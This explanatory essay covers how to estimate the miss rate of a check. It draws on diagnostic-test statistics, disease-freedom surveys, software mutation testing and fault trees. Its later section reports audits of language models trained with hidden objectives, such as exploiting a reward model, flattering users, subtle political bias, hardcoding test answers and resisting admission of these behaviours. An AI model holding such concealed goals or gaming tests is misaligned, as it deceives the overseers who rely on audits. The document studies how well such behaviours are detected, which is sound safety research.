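A test's sensitivity is the share of real cases it detects, and its miss rate is one minus the sensitivity. Its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. A patient with a negative result wants to know the probability of being free of the disease, which is called the negative predictive value. It depends on the test's sensitivity and specificity and on the prevalence, the share of the population that has the disease.

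### Why a poor test can look reassuring

Suppose doctors screen 10,000 people for a disease with a prevalence of 1%, using a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Negative result | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The test misses 10 cases. Of the 9,415 people with a negative result, 9,405 are healthy, so the negative predictive value is 99.9%. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, a short note for doctors, give the general formula. With sensitivity $Se$, specificity $Sp$ and prevalence $\pi$, it is

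$$\text{NPV} = \frac{Sp\,(1-\pi)}{(1-Se)\,\pi + Sp\,(1-\pi)}.$$

A test with the same specificity that misses 70% of cases would overlook 70 people instead of 10, yet its negative predictive value would still be 99.3% (9,405 out of 9,475). The disease is so rare that a doctor who tested nobody and told everyone they were healthy would be right 99% of the time. The poor test improves on that by 0.3 percentage points and the good one by 0.9.

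When the disease is common, the two tests differ widely. At a prevalence of 50%, the good test has a negative predictive value of about 90% and the poor one about 58%. Altman and Bland show the effect of prevalence with a liver scan. In a study where three quarters of the patients had an abnormal liver, only 54 of the 81 normal scans, or 67%, were correct. If a quarter of the patients had been abnormal, the figure would have been 95% with the same scan. They suggest judging a test partly by how much its result changes the probability of disease.

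Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by the negative likelihood ratio, $(1-Se)/Sp$, gives the odds after a negative result. The ratio is about 0.11 for the good test and 0.74 for the poor one, so a negative result cuts the odds by almost 90% with the good test and by about a quarter with the poor one. Among the 10,000 people, the chance of disease is 1 in 100 before the test. After a negative result, it is about 1 in 940 with the good test and 1 in 135 with the poor one.

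### Checking only the positives

To learn a test's sensitivity, researchers have to find the cases it missed. They do this by examining people with negative results using a more reliable method, the reference standard, which for many cancers is a biopsy. Doctors rarely biopsy people whose screening test was normal, because the procedure is invasive and expensive. Most missed cases therefore never enter the data, which makes the test look more sensitive than it is, an error called verification bias.

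Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among patients with biopsies, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. If the patients with biopsies are typical of their groups, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans have cancer, and so do 50 of the 400 with normal scans. The scan then detects 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%.

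This correction depends on very few people. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%. With one cancer it would have been 87%, and with none 100%. Even finding none would be weak evidence, since by the rule of three up to about 7.5% of the patients with normal scans could still have cancer. That is 30 people, enough to lower the sensitivity to 69%.

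Real studies have the same weakness. In one study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, 122 of 435 participants had the reference test, and the corrected sensitivity was 100%. Cronin and Vickers calculated that one missed case would have lowered it to 70%. They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the reference test. Its estimates of accuracy were about as imprecise as those from a study of 100 people who all had the reference test.

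The correction also assumes that the people with negative results who had the reference test are like those who did not. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, analysed a study that screened 403 men for prostate cancer with a blood test, an MRI scan and an ultrasound scan. Doctors advised a biopsy if any of the three was positive. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, because software had flagged something on his MRI scan. The simplest correction would put the number of missed cancers among the other 220 at either 0 or 220, depending on that one man's result. Day and colleagues repeat the recommendation to give the reference test to a random sample of people with negative results.

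### Biopsies for men with normal results

The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial came much closer to checking everyone. It enrolled 18,882 men aged 55 or over to test whether the drug finasteride prevents prostate cancer. Doctors screen for this cancer by measuring the blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein the prostate makes. According to the National Cancer Institute's question-and-answer document *Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial*, doctors in 1993 considered men with a PSA level of 4.0 nanograms per millilitre or less to be at very low risk. The trial admitted only men with a level of 3.0 or less and a normal rectal examination. Doctors repeated both tests every year for seven years and recommended a biopsy if the PSA level rose above 4.0 or the examination was abnormal. At the end, they recommended a biopsy to every man without a cancer diagnosis.

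In 2004 Thompson and colleagues published the results for men in the placebo group whose tests had stayed normal throughout. *Prostate Cancer Screening* (Zepf, 2005) reports that the researchers started with the group's 9,459 men and excluded those with incomplete data, a PSA level above 4.0, an abnormal examination or certain other complications. Another 17% of the eligible men declined a biopsy, which left 2,950. Biopsies found cancer in 449 of them, or 15.2%. The share was 6.6% among men with PSA levels up to 0.5 and 26.9% among those with levels between 3.1 and 4.0.

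The negative predictive value of these men's normal results was therefore about 85% for any cancer. It was about 98% for high-grade cancers, which have more abnormal-looking cells and tend to be more aggressive, because only 67 of the 449 cancers were high-grade. The true figures could be somewhat lower. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, notes that each biopsy took at least six samples, so the needle could miss a small tumour.

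Calculating a miss rate also requires the number of cancers that the test caught. *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* (Ankerst, Chi and colleagues, 2005) reports this for 5,587 men in the same placebo group who had had at least one biopsy. With a cutoff of 4.1, the PSA test detected 20.5% of the cancers and missed nearly 80%. A cutoff of 1.1 would have detected 83.4% of the cancers but also flagged 61% of the men without cancer.

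Three years earlier, Hoffman, Gilliland and colleagues (2002), in *Prostate-specific antigen testing accuracy in community practice*, had reported a sensitivity of 86% at almost the same cutoff. They used records from Albuquerque of more than 41,000 men who had taken the test, 2,620 of whom then had a biopsy. Men with a raised PSA level were 15 times as likely to have a biopsy as men with a normal level, which Hoffman and colleagues acknowledged could distort their results.

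Verification bias probably explains much of the gap between 86% and 20.5%, but the trial's 20.5% is also biased. The trial excluded men whose PSA level was already above 3.0, and with them many of the cancers that the test detects most easily. The test's sensitivity would probably be higher in men who had never been screened.

Doctors also disagreed about whether the missed cancers mattered. Zepf describes an editorial in which Carter pointed out that autopsies often find prostate cancer in men who died of other causes, and that cancers at low PSA levels are less likely to be clinically significant. The trial data partly support him. A randomly chosen man with any prostate cancer had a higher PSA level than a man without one 68% of the time. A man with a cancer of the highest grade had a higher level than a man with a lower-grade cancer or none 83% of the time. The miss rate therefore depends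 on which cancers count as cases.

*Does It Make Sense to Perform Prostate Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Men with Normal PSA* (2026) found no clinically significant cancer in 42 men with PSA levels below 2, whereas the trial had found some even at the lowest levels. The results are compatible because, by the rule of three, finding no cases in 42 men is consistent with a rate of up to about 7%, and the trial's rates at those levels were 2% or less.

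### Obvious cases and late cases

Researchers can also overestimate sensitivity by trying a test on cases that are too easy, a problem known as spectrum bias. Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in 1978 that a test may seem better than it is if the patients in the study cover too narrow a range. One of their examples was the carcinoembryonic antigen test, a blood test for cancer that raised hopes at first and then disappointed.

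In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain how this effect arises. Many diseases range from clearly absent to clearly present, and tests make most of their mistakes near the dividing line. Hospital patients often have advanced disease, far from that line, while people who come for screening more often have early or mild disease. A test developed in a hospital will therefore typically have lower sensitivity in the general population.

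They illustrate this with an invented test for bacterial infection. In the first evaluation, the infected patients come from an ear, nose and throat clinic and the healthy ones from an orthopaedic clinic, and both sensitivity and specificity are 97%. In the second, which uses the general population, sensitivity is 72% and specificity is 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with colds have the infection, the first figures imply that about 1 in 290 patients with a negative result has it, and the second imply about 1 in 31.

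When researchers cannot examine people with negative results, they can wait to see who becomes ill. In breast screening they count interval cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) define these in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* as cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. Their trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammography with AI support or to the standard procedure, in which two people read each image. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

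The medical reference service epocrates gives the standard procedure's sensitivity as 73.8%. Combined with the rate of 1.76, this implies that standard screening found about five cancers per 1,000 women. About 99.3% of all the women screened had no cancer that would come to light in this period. Among those with a negative mammogram, the figure was about 99.8%, even though the procedure missed about a quarter of the cancers.

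Interval cancers are an imperfect measure of missed cases. Some started growing after the mammogram, so it could not have detected them. The measure also leaves out cancers that were visible on the mammogram but grew so slowly that they caused no symptoms before the next round. Hoffman and colleagues raised this second problem about a study that compared stored blood samples with diagnoses over the following ten years, because the study could not include cancers that never caused symptoms.

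### Testing again

Repeating a test may not reduce the miss rate much, because a test often misses a case for a lasting reason, such as a tumour that releases little PSA, and the next test will probably miss it for the same reason. If the mistakes were independent, a test that misses 10% of cases would miss only 1% when done twice and 0.1% when done three times.

Suppose that a share $c$ of cases is invisible to the test, and that it misses each of the others with probability $m$, independently each time. After $k$ tests, the share of cases still undetected is

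$$c + (1-c)\,m^k.$$

If $c$ is 5% and $m$ is about 5.3%, a single test misses 10% of cases. Two tests miss about 5.3%, not 1%, and repeating the test cannot bring the share below 5%. Getting below 5% requires a different kind of test that can detect the remaining cases.

The prostate trial shows how large this effect can be. If each annual PSA test had detected 20.5% of cancers independently of the others, seven tests would have missed about 20% of the cancers that were present throughout. According to *Getting It Right*, an article on clinical trials, more than half of the men with cancer in the placebo group had normal PSA tests and rectal examinations for the whole trial. Part of the difference may be due to cancers that developed late.

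### Does a negative result make people careless?

Doctors worry that people with a negative result will feel safer than they are, ignore later symptoms or stop looking after their health. Petticrew, Sowden and colleagues reviewed the evidence for Britain's health service in *False-negative results in screening programmes* (2000). They concluded that every screening programme, even a good one, misses cases, and that this may delay the detection of breast and cervical cancer. Most of the studies offered only anecdotes, and just one gave direct evidence of the psychological effects of a missed case. It found that parents who had wrongly received a negative result from screening in pregnancy were less accepting of their affected child and more inclined to blame others.

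Cooper, Harvie and French (2017), in *Do negative screening test results cause false reassurance?*, compared people who had received negative results with people who had not been screened. Their nine studies contained 55 measures of perceived risk, worry, health habits and self-rated health, some taken up to 11 years later. The differences were usually small and seldom statistically significant. They concluded that false reassurance should not count as a significant harm of screening, although they rated the studies' risk of bias as high. Petrie and Sherriff (2013), in *Normal diagnostic test results do not reassure patients*, analysed the effect of testing patients who were unlikely to have serious disease. They concluded that a normal result may not reassure these patients as doctors intend.

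These studies don't rule out the most worrying possibility, that people who have the disease but test negative then delay seeing a doctor about a symptom. In the example with 10,000 people, 9,405 of the 9,415 negative results are correct, so the average reaction to a negative result reveals almost nothing about the ten people with the disease. Cooper and colleagues examined four kinds of outcome, but how long people waited before seeing a doctor about a symptom was not among them.

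### Negative trials

Clinical trials present the same difficulty when they find no difference between two treatments. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling such trials "negative", since many are too small to detect a difference that matters. They cited a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins in the gullet. The researchers had calculated they needed 1,800 patients, but enrolled 100 and concluded that the treatments were equally effective. Their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

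That trial had only a 5% chance of reaching a statistically significant result if the difference the researchers were looking for was real. By the usual convention, it also had about a 5% chance if there was no difference. Its negative likelihood ratio was therefore $0.95/0.95$, or 1, so finding nothing was no evidence either way. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting the difference would have a ratio of about 0.11, the same as the good screening test. Finding nothing in that trial would be substantial evidence that no such difference exists.

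Small trials can also miss a real effect. Altman and Bland described 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack. Only five found a statistically significant benefit, but the combined results showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Doctors were slow to recognise this because they had read the individual trials as negative.

Altman and Bland advised anyone told there is "no evidence" of a danger to ask whether anyone has collected data and, if so, how large an effect the data could not rule out. One of their examples was whether people could catch mad cow disease (bovine spongiform encephalopathy) from cattle. Seven months later, the British government announced that exposure to the disease was the most likely explanation for ten cases of a new, fatal brain disease in people.

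### Showing that a country is free of a disease

Altman and Bland thought it impossible to prove that two things are unrelated. Veterinary epidemiologists are asked for a similar proof, because trade in animals can depend on a country's claim to be free of a disease. They cannot test every animal with a perfect test, so they choose a minimum prevalence $P$, called the design prevalence, and show that a survey would probably have found the disease if at least that share of animals had it.

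An animal chosen at random is infected with probability $P$, and the test detects the infection with probability $Se$. The chance that $n$ animals all test negative is $(1-P \times Se)^n$, so the sensitivity of the whole survey is

$$SSe = 1-(1-P \times Se)^n.$$

With a minimum prevalence of 1%, a test that detects half of the infected animals and a sample of 600, the survey's sensitivity is $1 - 0.995^{600}$, or about 95%. To reach the same sensitivity, the survey would need about 300 animals with a perfect test and about 3,000 with a test that detected 10% of infections. Even a poor test can therefore support a strong claim if its sensitivity is known. If the epidemiologists assumed that the test detected 50% of infections when it really detected 10%, the sensitivity of their 600-animal survey would be 45% instead of 95%.

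The probability that the country is free of the disease also depends on how likely that was before the survey. If the earlier probability was $F$ and all the animals test negative, it becomes

$$\frac{F}{F+(1-F)(1-SSe)}.$$

This is the formula for negative predictive value, applied to a country instead of a patient, and it assumes that further tests resolve any false alarms. The survey of 600 animals raises a 50% probability that the country is free of infection to about 95%, and a 90% probability to about 99.5%. A country that began at 10%, perhaps because its neighbours were infected, would reach only 69%.

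The calculation assumes that either no animals are infected or at least 1% are. If 0.1% were infected, the same survey would have only a 26% chance of finding the disease. The 1% minimum is reasonable for a contagious disease, because an established infection usually spreads. It is harder to justify for something that does not spread, such as a manufacturing defect or a mechanism in a neural network. If the test never detects a particular strain, a survey of any size also gives no upper limit on how common that strain is. The same is true of a set of test answers when the judge cannot recognise certain failures.

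For some diseases the minimum is much lower than 1%. *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling* uses a minimum of 0.2% of herds for two viral diseases of cattle, taken from the international animal health code. Even if a survey detected every infected herd it sampled, it would need to sample about 1,500 herds to reach a sensitivity of 95%.

Surveys of that size are expensive, but countries have other sources of evidence, such as slaughterhouse inspections and farmers' reports of sick animals. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (2007) introduced a way to use them. Epidemiologists draw a scenario tree for each source, showing the steps by which it could detect an infected animal, and estimate the source's sensitivity from the probability of each step. If the sources are independent, their chances of missing the disease multiply, so two sources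 with sensitivities of 80% and 75% have a combined sensitivity of 95%. Sources that miss the same animals add less, as a repeated PSA test does.

Evidence from earlier years also counts, but for less, because the disease may have entered the country since. If a country has a 95% probability of being free of the disease this year and a 5% chance of importing it during the next, its probability of being free falls to about 90%. Another negative survey of 600 animals would then raise that probability to about 99.5%.

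The Institute for Disease Modeling (2023) has extended the method to polio in people, which health workers look for in two ways. They test everyone whom doctors report with sudden limp paralysis, which covers the whole country but finds only infections that cause symptoms. They also test the environment for the virus, which can reveal infections without symptoms, but only among the part of the population that the sampling sites cover.

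## Can the miss rate of an interpretability method be measured?

Doctors learn how many cases a screening test misses by giving some of the people with negative results a more reliable test. Interpretability researchers have no test as conclusive as a biopsy for whether a network contains a hidden mechanism, but they can deliberately train a mechanism into a network and check whether a method finds it. Software testers have planted faults in programs for decades and have found that the results can mislead.

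### Testability

The software equivalent of sensitivity is testability. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, define it as the probability that the oracle (the check that decides whether a test passed) rejects a test, given that the program is faulty and the tester draws the input from a stated distribution. Testability therefore depends on the inputs and the oracle as well as the program. If a faulty program gives a wrong answer on 1 input in 100, and an oracle that checks only the outputs detects half of the wrong answers, the testability is 1 in 200.

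Suppose that a program has testability $t$ if it is faulty, and that the tester gave it a probability $P$ of being fault-free before testing. After the program passes $T$ independent tests, the probability that it is fault-free is

$$\frac{P}{P+(1-t)^T(1-P)}.$$

This is the formula for negative predictive value, with a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of $1-(1-t)^T$.

Bertolino and Strigini used an example to show why $P$ matters. Suppose that 95% of faulty programs would fail a certain series of tests, and that only 200 out of 10,000 programs are fault-free. About 490 of the 9,800 faulty programs will pass along with the 200 fault-free ones, so a program that passes has only a 29% chance of being fault-free. A tester might still claim "95% confidence" that it has no faults, and that figure would be the same for a program by "notorious incompetents" as for one by the best company in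 the field.

High testability isn't always desirable either. A faulty program that fails often is easier to catch, but does more damage if testers miss it. Suppose that $P$ is 10%, the tests match real use, and the program passes 1,000 of them. With a testability of 1 in 10,000, the expected failure rate in use is about 1 in 11,000. With a testability of 1 in 500, it is about 1 in 900, or 12 times as high. The expected failure rate drops again only at much higher testability, because a faulty program would then almost certainly have failed one of the tests.

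Checking a program's internal state makes it more testable without making it fail more often, because testers may notice an error even when the output is correct. Interpretability could do the same for a neural network, because a researcher who can recognise a harmful mechanism doesn't have to wait for the network to misbehave.

Estimating testability is the hard part. Testers can plant simple faults and count how many they detect, but Bertolino and Strigini considered this untrustworthy for complex software, because nobody knows what the real faults are like. Many failures in large, mature systems come from subtle problems, such as mismatches between modules, that are hard to imitate. The problem is worst for very good software, because nobody has seen the kinds of fault it might still contain.

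### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

Mutation testing, which Inozemtseva and Holmes used to compare test suites, is a common way to plant faults. Testers make slightly altered copies of a program, called mutants, typically by replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" or deleting a statement. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests catch.

For *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali, Inozemtseva, Holmes and colleagues collected 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs, along with the tests that exposed them. For each bug, they compared the developers' test suite with and without a test that exposed it. If mutants resemble real bugs, the suite with that test should also catch more mutants.

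The new tests caught additional mutants for 73% of the bugs, but not for the other 95. The researchers thought that better mutation tools could imitate 32 of these, but saw no obvious way to imitate the remaining 63, or 17% of the total. Most of those 63 came from a wrong algorithm, which no single small change would reproduce. Another came from a program that checked whether $u \times v$ was zero when it should have checked whether $u$ or $v$ was zero. The two checks are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but on a computer the product of two large whole numbers can wrap round to zero.

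Test suites with higher mutation scores were also more likely to detect the real bugs, even after the researchers controlled for coverage. This supports using mutants to compare test suites, but not converting a mutation score into a miss rate, since a suite that catches 90% of mutants could miss far more than 10% of real bugs. The study also covered only bugs that developers had already found and could reproduce with a test.

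Planted faults can be too hard to detect as well as too easy. Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants were similar to real faults, but that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect. According to Just and colleagues, only one of the eight programs in that study contained real faults, so the evidence was thin. Other researchers repeated the work with a different mutation tool and found only a weak relationship between catching mutants and catching real faults in the same program.

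### Auditing models with planted behaviours

In 2025, Marks and colleagues tried the same approach on a language model. They trained it to have a hidden objective of exploiting the reward model, which scores its answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques available, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes the discovery to inspecting active features.

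The study showed that such an audit can succeed, but it could not establish a miss rate. Three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as 25%, at 95% confidence. All four teams examined the same model, so the study tested only one hidden objective. The same people couldn't repeat the exercise once they knew the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and built a larger collection of models. They planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and praising everything that Anthropic researchers show the model. They made four models with each behaviour, 56 in all, which differ in how the researchers planted the behaviour and how strongly the model resists admitting it.

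The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one other tool. It then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool. The table shows some of the average success rates.

| What the agent could use | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
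| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words were supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a change to the model's activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

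The three best tools did not require access to the model's internals. Each used a helper model to write varied prompts. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

The interpretability tools helped with some models but not others. Averaged over the five tools that used the model's internals, the success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On the models that most strongly resisted confessing, these tools did worse than chat alone. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average for any type of model, but they could help in individual cases. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed towards regulation and criticism of government. Two of the methods that use only outputs succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

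Part of the miss rate comes from the investigator rather than the tool. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigating agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A better investigator might have found it with the same features, so a miss rate applies to a tool used by a particular kind of auditor.

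Success also varied widely between behaviours. With chat alone, the agent found a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a model's tendency to defer to users who were wrong in only 17 of 64. With the Petri summaries, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. Repeating a chat audit would therefore help much more with some behaviours than with others, as with repeated PSA tests. A different method may find cases that the first one tends to miss.

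Researchers also have to confirm that the planted behaviour is there, because otherwise a correct negative result would count as a miss. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models built on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their planted behaviour in more than half of their answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. The method under test worked on all seven, but by the exact calculation this only supports a sensitivity of at least about 65%.

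A second check is whether planting the behaviour has made the model abnormal in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reviews what earlier studies measured in model organisms, meaning models with a behaviour planted for research. Six of the studies it lists, including the one by Marks and colleagues, reported how often the model showed the behaviour, but only one of those six explicitly reported whether the model's internal activity still looked natural.

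Some benchmarks are designed to isolate what interpretability adds. *Pando* (2026) trains models to give yes-or-no answers by applying a decision rule to ten named pieces of information. An agent sees some of a model's answers and tries to predict others. Some agents also receive the results of interpretability tools for the same questions, so comparing them with agents that see only the answers shows whether the tools improve prediction.

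### What finding 18 out of 20 would show

Suppose that researchers plant 20 different behaviours and an interpretability method finds 18 of them. The estimated sensitivity is 90%, but with so few cases the true figure could be much lower. To find the lowest sensitivity $s$ that is still plausible, they can ask how small $s$ can be before a result of 18 or better would have less than a 5% chance. They solve

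$$\sum_{k=18}^{20} \binom{20}{k} s^k (1-s)^{20-k} = 0.05,$$

which gives $s \approx 0.72$. At 95% confidence, the method could therefore miss up to 28% of cases like these. Even if it found all 20, the bound on the miss rate would be about 14%. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% would take about 300 planted behaviours without a single miss.

This calculation assumes that the 20 behaviours are independent draws from the kind of behaviour that matters, but researchers plant behaviours they can think of, not a random sample. Counting audits rather than behaviours can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. AuditBench involves 896 runs for each tool, but only 14 different behaviours. Even if a method found all 14 every time, the lower bound on its sensitivity to new behaviours would be only about 81%.

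### Are planted behaviours the easy cases?

Spectrum bias makes a medical test look more sensitive than it is when the study uses patients with obvious disease. Planted behaviours may be similarly obvious, because researchers usually plant them by training a finished model further on a narrow subject, which can leave traces that ordinary training would not. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to keep a word secret. An auditor can often find the word by looking for concepts that are active in the model but absent from the conversation.

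Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method affects detection. They planted three harmless behaviours in two small models with about a billion parameters each: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that different versions showed the same behaviour about equally often. Any large difference in detection would then come mainly from the training method.

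One of the detection methods was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. On average, it led to the correct behaviour being identified 41.1% of the time in models that the researchers had trained directly. The rate fell to 16.3% in new models that learned the same behaviours by imitating the first models' answers, although the new models showed the behaviours about as often. It was 10.8% when the researchers instead worked the behaviour into the data for a late stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how an unintended behaviour might arise.

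If further checks resolve every false alarm, a negative result from a method with 41.1% sensitivity cuts the odds of a hidden behaviour by about 41%, compared with only about 11% at 10.8% sensitivity. Applying a miss rate measured on the easier models to the harder ones would therefore greatly overstate how much a negative result lowers the odds.

The best results generally also required comparing the model with a version from before the researchers planted the behaviours. Auditors of a new commercial model often lack that earlier version. The results also changed with the base model, so a miss rate measured on one may not apply to another. The models were small and the behaviours harmless, so it remains unclear how well the methods would work on deception in a large model.

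Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviours that nobody had planted. They collected unexpected answers from ordinary models and edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B was shown a short piece of code that generates random numbers from 2 to 11, and in 26 of 30 answers it gave the range as 2 to 9. Renaming two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30, which showed that the original names had caused the mistake.

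They then gave another AI model a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions did not improve when it could use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a tool that describes internal activity in words. This held for two target models and three families of predicting model. The tools usually revealed both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them.

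This result fits with spectrum bias, but the task also differed from an audit, because the predictor already knew about the behaviour and had to identify its cause, whereas an auditor usually has to discover that a hidden behaviour exists. The researchers also barred the tools from altering the model's activity, because that would have come close to running the experiment itself. This failure doesn't prove the tools would miss an unplanted danger, but it weakens the case for applying success rates from planted behaviours to unplanted ones.

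The bias could also go the other way, because the AuditBench models were trained to resist admitting their behaviour, while an accidental quirk might come with no such resistance. Planted behaviours could therefore be harder to find than common accidental faults but easier to find than a danger that arises gradually during training and that the model conceals well. Researchers cannot tell how far off their estimate is without a sample of the dangers they are worried about.

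### The missing base rate

To estimate the probability that a model is safe, auditors need both a reliable miss rate and the prevalence, the share of comparable models that contain the danger. Nobody has measured the prevalence. Suppose a method with a sensitivity of 72% finds nothing, and further checks resolve any false alarms. If the auditors thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance of a hidden objective, the chance is now about 22%. If they began at 10%, it is about 3%.

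The benchmarks cannot show how likely a model is to have a dangerous behaviour before it is audited, because researchers plant a behaviour in every model to be audited. AuditBench also provides little information about false alarms. The agent makes ten guesses about each model and succeeds if one is right, with no penalty for the other nine. It would presumably also produce ten guesses about a model with no planted behaviour. To measure specificity, researchers would have to include such models and count how often the auditors wrongly reported a danger. But ordinary models have quirks of their own, so it would be hard to certify any of them as clean.

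### One model is not a herd

The formula that veterinary epidemiologists use to show that a country is probably free of a disease depends on testing many animals. An auditor with one model and a method of known sensitivity would have to decide what to treat as the equivalent of an animal before using the formula.

Researchers can, for example, draw thousands of conversations at random from real use. The formula gives an upper bound on how often a behaviour occurs in conversations like those, if the auditors know how often they recognise it when it occurs. The bound does not rule out a mechanism that acts only when a user types a phrase missing from the sample.

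Researchers could instead sample the entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, but a dangerous mechanism could correspond to a single entry. If auditors inspected 10,000 of the 34 million entries in the largest Sonnet dictionary at random, they would have about a 1 in 3,400 chance of including that entry, and no chance if the dictionary had no entry for the mechanism. Auditing the same network 10,000 times does not help either, because every audit will miss a mechanism that the method cannot detect.

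The closest equivalent of a herd is a set of models trained separately by the same procedure. Gross and colleagues trained 151 tiny networks this way. If a method has 72% sensitivity, finding no danger in about 415 models would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of the models the procedure produces contain that danger. Developers could train that many small models, but not that many of the largest ones, which they may train only once. The result would also describe the procedure rather than any single model, so the model a developer released could still contain the danger.

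## Why can no fault tree or hazard list be shown to be complete?

Measuring a miss rate requires known cases, and the engineers who built the first large nuclear power plants had no past meltdowns to count. They estimated the probability of such an accident with fault trees, diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The arithmetic is simple and exact, but it covers only the causes that someone included in the diagram.

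### From the top event to the cut sets

An analyst starts with the unwanted event, called the top event, and asks what could directly cause it. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. The analyst then repeats the question for each cause until reaching basic events, such as a pump failing to start, whose probability can be estimated from records.

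Suppose a cooling system has two pumps, A and B, which draw on the same tank, C, and either pump can supply enough water. The top event, "no cooling water", occurs if A and B both fail, or if C ruptures. A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. PTC's software manual page *Fussell-Vesely Importance* defines a cut set as minimal if removing any one event would stop it from being a cut set. Here the minimal cut sets are {A, B} and {C}. The set {A, B, C} is also a cut set, but it is not minimal because it would still be a cut set without C.

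If each pump fails with probability $10^{-3}$, the tank ruptures with probability $10^{-6}$, and the three events are independent, the probability of the top event is

$$P(A)P(B) + P(C) - P(A)P(B)P(C) \approx 10^{-6} + 10^{-6} = 2 \times 10^{-6}.$$

The cut sets also show where an improvement would help. A third pump would reduce the first term to $10^{-9}$, but the total would only halve, because the tank would still rupture just as often.

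Reactor analysts combine fault trees with event trees, which run in the opposite direction. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the cooling system then fails with probability $2 \times 10^{-6}$, that branch occurs about twice in a billion years.

### One cause that nobody drew

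Suppose the two pumps stand in the same room and a flood there would disable both. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several parts assumed to fail independently. If the flood has a probability of $10^{-4}$ and the analyst left it out of the tree, the true probability of losing the cooling water is about $1.02 \times 10^{-4}$, about fifty times the calculated figure. Other mistakes change the result much less. If pump A were three times as likely to fail as the analyst thought, the total would only double, to $4 \times 10^{-6}$.

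Better records of each pump would not reveal the flood. If the figure of $10^{-3}$ comes from all of pump A's past failures, it already includes those caused by the flood, about a tenth of the total, so the records match the tree. An engineer would have to compare the two pumps' records to notice that when one has failed, the other has failed too about one time in ten. Adding a third pump to the same room would lower the calculated probability of losing all the pumps but leave the true probability almost unchanged.

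Adding a box labelled "any other cause" under the top OR gate would make a fault tree complete by definition. But the tree provides no probability for that box, so evidence that the probability is small has to come from elsewhere.

### How engineers make the lists

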